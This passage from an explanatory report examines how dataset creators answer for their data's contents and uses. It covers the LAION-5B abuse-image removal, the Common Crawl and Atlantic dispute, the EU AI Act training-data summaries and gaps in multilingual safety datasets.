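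Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, checked for such mismatches. They audited 25 cases, each the Hausa, Swahili or French part of a dataset for testing or training models to handle harmful content. They read each paper's methods and, where they could, opened the released files. One paper described 986 Hausa items, but the released dataset had 300. Another team set a minimum translation quality score of 70 but released Hausa policy documents that scored 66.37. The Swahili documents scored 93.30, so an average over both languages would have hidden the low Hausa score.

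Only six of the 25 parts came with a figure for how well annotators agreed on the labels in that language. The lowest was 0.13, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It belongs to a Swahili collection that Onuoha and colleagues consider one of the most carefully made, with local fact-checkers as annotators and a full statement about its data. They attribute the low figure to the categories, which the annotators could not reliably tell apart. Ranking the parts by their published figures would put this collection last and leave out the 19 parts that have none. The audit is itself limited because a single person rated each part, although the team reviewed doubtful cases together.

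Conferences could remove this penalty for candor by requiring everyone to report the same figures. Winata and colleagues report that by 2025, NeurIPS required dataset authors to provide a public link, a license, a checklist and metadata in Croissant, a standard format that software can read. It also encouraged datasheets. Two other leading machine learning conferences, ICML and ICLR, required neither datasheets nor checklists for dataset papers. The NeurIPS rules make a dataset easier to find and inspect, but they mostly require descriptions of the data and do not measure its quality.

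## Releasing a dataset and answering for its uses

Once a team releases a dataset, anyone can copy it and train models for purposes the team never considered. When Orr and Crawford asked who should answer for the results, creators mostly named their lawyers and the people who use the data, though some also admitted that they had made the important decisions themselves.

### Lawyers and licenses

At companies, lawyers often decided what form a dataset could take. Google's legal department let C4's creators publish only instructions for rebuilding their cleaned web text from Common Crawl, not the text itself. One creator explained that Google never wanted to call some web content better than other web content. The restriction moved the legal risk to whoever followed the instructions, but it didn't keep the text from circulating, because Dodge and colleagues later offered a finished copy for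 download.

Some creators could publish only links to images. If the owner deletes a photo, its link stops working and later users can't download it. That helps people who control the web page, but not people who appear in a stranger's photo.

YFCC100M's creators relied on Creative Commons licenses, which let copyright holders permit reuse on conditions such as giving credit. One creator said, "Because people annotated creative common, we could just publish that." Orr and Crawford object that this treats a license as consent, even though creators recognized that uploaders rarely knew their data might be used for machine learning. A Flickr user who allowed reuse of a vacation photo may have imagined it on a travel blog. The license also covers only the photographer's copyright, so the people in the picture may not have agreed.

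### Users and unenforceable terms

Creators felt unqualified to advise users about the law in other countries. Sebastian Nagel let Common Crawl's users decide what they could legally do, and said there was "no practical way to enforce our terms of use". He could not know what people did with the data on their own computers.

Dataset creators can enforce their conditions more easily when the use is public. GLUE's creators asked users to cite the datasets that the benchmark combines, and when they saw papers that didn't cite them, they tried to message the authors. This approach doesn't work when a company trains a private model and publishes nothing.

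All the creators reported uses they had not expected. IEMOCAP, for example, began as a by-product of a research project. Many such uses are harmless. Researchers used one set of product reviews, meant for recommendation systems, to study whether text is positive or negative.

### Accountability distancing

Julian McAuley called privacy and consent "real concerns" for scraped data. He said his team hadn't thought much about them, and that they might never have made Amazon Reviews if they had. A C4 creator said something in the team's process "feels kind of bad and wrong in certain ways", and blamed the project's goals and constraints.

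Orr and Crawford use "accountability distancing" to describe the wider pattern in which creators see no way to control, or stay responsible for, a dataset's contents or its eventual uses. But responsibility for each should be considered separately, because creators have much more control over the contents than over the uses.

Creators are largely right that they have limited control over later uses. Only one person at Common Crawl could prepare its data, and he could not have supervised thousands of users. A company that downloads a dataset to build a surveillance product also makes its own decisions, and it usually has more money and lawyers than the dataset's creators.

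The same defense is weaker for a dataset's contents, because creators picked the sources and filters and decided when to stop checking. Lawyers at Google narrowed those choices, but nothing in the C4 creator's account suggests that the lawyers stopped the team from looking at what its word list deleted.

Orr and Crawford argue that creators can't compare themselves to a neutral platform, because a dataset shapes every model that people train on it. The argument is good when applied to a dataset's contents, since someone who trains a model on C4 gets the gaps left by its filter and may not know about them. It is less convincing about how people use a dataset, because the harm from a face-recognition system depends heavily on who runs it and why.

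Creators do have one form of control over later uses, which is the decision to release the data at all.

### YFCC100M and the Darfur images

Other people used YFCC100M's Flickr photos to build MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset. According to Orr and Crawford, companies, governments and law enforcement have used MegaFace to improve facial recognition and surveillance. A YFCC100M creator said the dataset is "staying there forever" and that the team should probably have dealt with privacy issues but "only addressed them legally", partly because nobody knew how successful the dataset would be.

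Julien Cornebise faced a similar decision before he worked on WorldStrat. He developed a dataset of satellite images of refugee camps, displaced people and destroyed villages in Darfur, Sudan. The area was unmapped, and he worried that a military or terrorist group could use the images, or tools built with them, to find the villages. The team never released the dataset.

Cornebise could identify in advance who might be harmed and by whom, but the risk from YFCC100M was spread over a huge number of people, and the photos were already public. The dataset's creators could still have considered what people might do with millions of faces, and left out recognizable people or released a smaller collection.

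Keeping the Darfur images private also meant that aid groups and other researchers could not use or check them. Nobody can know whether releasing them would have led to an attack. Cornebise later helped release a different satellite dataset, WorldStrat, partly for charities. He told Orr and Crawford that creators who foresee a harm should look for a way to prevent it, or at least warn users if they can't.

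### What creators advise

The fifth recommendation in *Building Better Datasets* is to define a dataset's intended users and uses, think about possible misuse, and remove content that people could misuse. The sixth is to take privacy and consent more seriously than the law requires.

Nagel recommended "relatively polite settings" for scraping. A polite crawler identifies itself, limits how often it requests pages and doesn't collect more than it needs. It also follows robots.txt, a file where a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should avoid.

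Some creators accept removal requests, and a tool called Have I Been Trained? lets people check whether they appear in certain datasets. But people have to suspect they are in a dataset first. Orr and Crawford would prefer an opt-in system, in which creators include only people who have agreed. A team that films volunteers can ask each of them, but nobody has a workable way to ask everyone behind billions of web pages. An opt-in dataset would also be much smaller, and the people who agreed might differ from those who didn't.

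Creators disagreed about whether scraping needs consent. Jenia Jitsev of LAION-5B argued that whatever people can crawl is already public. A C4 creator said that posting something online doesn't mean agreeing to let a language model memorize it.

Amir Zamir suggested putting warning labels on the download pages of old datasets, with links to better alternatives. He observed that creators rarely retire a dataset voluntarily and usually do so because of copyright problems or inappropriate content. Only people who visit the download page would see the label, and datasets also circulate elsewhere. Someone uploaded TweetEval to the dataset library Hugging Face without its creators' names, and the file-sharing site Academic Torrents still distributes datasets that their creators have withdrawn.

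Most of these measures become weaker after people have made copies:

| Measure | What it can do | What it can't do once copies circulate |
|---|---|---|
| State intended uses | Help careful users avoid unsuitable tasks | Stop people who ignore the statement |
| Remove risky content before release | Keep that content out of every copy | Fix anything the team missed |
| Crawl politely | Respect sites that already block crawlers | Recall pages collected before a site blocked them |
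| Publish links only | Let owners prevent future downloads | Delete images that people have saved |
| Accept removal requests | Clean the official version | Clean old copies, derived datasets or trained models |
| Ask for opt-in consent | Leave out people who never agreed | Recall data when someone changes their mind |
| Label or retire the dataset | Warn visitors to the official page | Warn people who download it elsewhere |

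### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is the clearest test of removal and retirement in the sample. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched the dataset for child sexual abuse images. He relied mainly on hashes, digital fingerprints that let a program recognize a known image without anyone looking at it. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that he found 3,226 suspected cases and outside organizations confirmed 1,008.

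That is about one confirmed image in every 5.8 million. A person viewing one random image per second without a break would take about 67 days on average to see one, so only an automated search could realistically have found them.

LAION, the non-profit behind the dataset, withdrew it on December 19, 2023, a day before the report came out (LAION, 2024). LAION complained that it had learned of the problem from journalists, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Earlier notice would have allowed a faster withdrawal, but the delay doesn't explain why LAION's filters let the links through.

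On August 30, 2024, LAION released a cleaned version called Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. It had compared the original with more than 16 million hashes from two child-protection groups, plus Thiel's list, and removed 2,236 matching links, including all 1,008 confirmed ones. Many of the rest were probably dead. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit, but that applies only to material the groups knew about by July 2024, since an image nobody had reported would have no hash to match.

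LAION could have done at least part of this work earlier. By early 2023 it had already hashed its images to stop anyone from slipping false ones into the dataset, and it was already a partner of one of the two groups, the Internet Watch Foundation. But that group's lists produced only 18 matches, while those of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection produced 1,129. A reasonable check with LAION's existing partner would therefore have missed nearly all of the links.

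LAION also urged people with old copies to switch to the new version or delete any links missing from it. The new version leaves out tens of millions of other links, so comparing the versions doesn't reveal which links lead to abuse images. This is a clever way to clean existing copies, though LAION can't make anyone use it.

Cleaning a dataset does not change the models that people have already trained on it. A practitioner gave Gopinath and colleagues the example of a line drawn through data about several people. If one person's point is deleted, the line still reflects it until someone calculates a new one. Thiel praised LAION's work but wanted "tainted models" withdrawn as well, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The company Runway had left an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face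 until the day before LAION re-released the dataset, more than eight months after LAION had withdrawn it.

### Common Crawl and The Atlantic

Common Crawl handles removal requests differently, which led to a public dispute on November 4, 2025. In *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, in The Atlantic, Reisner (2025) accused Common Crawl of giving AI companies a "back door" to subscription-only news and of apparently lying to publishers about it.

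Part of the evidence came from Common Crawl's own search tool. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that the tool showed "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 through 2022, although most of those crawls contained New York Times articles. Reisner found similar false results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had used the tool and concluded that Common Crawl had removed its articles.

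Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight*. He denied lying and wrote that the crawler follows robots.txt, never logs in to websites and does not go behind paywalls. He explained that Common Crawl can't edit its archive files without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides the old ones from its public tools. He added that the search tool was never meant to confirm removals for legal purposes.

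Both sides therefore agree that articles can remain in the old files after a publisher asks for their removal. Skrenta's explanation makes deliberate deception less certain, but a publisher who reads "no captures" will naturally think the archive has no copies. Common Crawl could easily fix this by changing the message to "hidden from search, still in the archive".

The paywall claims may also be compatible. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor and then cover it with a subscription notice in the browser. A crawler that saves the page without running the site's code can collect the article without logging in or bypassing any barrier. Skrenta's technical description doesn't settle whether such a publisher has made the article public, which is a question about consent.

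Reisner also raised the issue of donations from AI companies. PPC Land reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023. Skrenta said that donors have no control over what Common Crawl collects or removes, and that running the archive costs millions of dollars. The donations give Common Crawl a reason to keep AI companies happy, but they aren't evidence that anyone changed a decision because of them.

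### Who answers for training data in 2026

A German court has treated making a dataset separately from what companies later do with it. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for using one of his pictures, and on December 10, 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION. As Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains, the court accepted that LAION had made the dataset for research. Possible commercial use by companies did not change this, because they had no decisive influence on LAION. The ruling doesn't decide whether companies may train generative models on the data. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V* lists the case as pending at Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

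The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models, rather than dataset creators, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The duty began on August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

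The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and corrections, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened a complaint tool. Complaints matter because the European Commission does not plan to audit the training content itself.

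The summaries published so far are often too vague to help a complainant. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gave them mostly a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Most providers named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and none listed the websites their own crawlers had visited. Without the version, a newspaper can't tell which monthly crawl to search for its articles.

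The grades come from the lab's own framework, and its count of 20 missing summaries depends on which models need separate ones. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab concedes that one summary might be enough if Sol is built on Luna. The complaint about missing version numbers is stronger because anyone can check it.

Companies also decide for themselves which data they may use. Gopinath and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organizations between April and June 2026, and report that data must now be lawful before it is considered for training foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. This finding rests mainly on one participant, whose team accepts only data with a permissive license or an explicit contract. That participant also described "the impossibility of knowing what is legal data and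 what's illegal data". Nine of the 16 worked on cars or other safety-critical systems, and the automotive participants put accurate sensors and representative data ahead of privacy law.

These organizations also split responsibility for quality. One team looked after a data source, another a model and a third the checks, but nobody was responsible for the whole chain. An error could therefore pass through several stages that each looked correct. The problem was simpler on C4's team, where nobody took charge of the dataset.

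Benchmark creators often don't know whether anyone uses their work. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five developers of benchmarks that test whether AI systems behave safely. Only one regularly updated his benchmark, and he estimated an expiration date for each dataset he published. The others had not updated theirs and had no plans to. One of them had intended to maintain his but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone had adopted it.

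Five people recruited largely through professional networks and social media can't represent the field, but their problem is practical, and companies could help by reporting which benchmarks they use. The EU summaries won't include this, because they cover the content a company used to train a model, not benchmarks it used only for testing.
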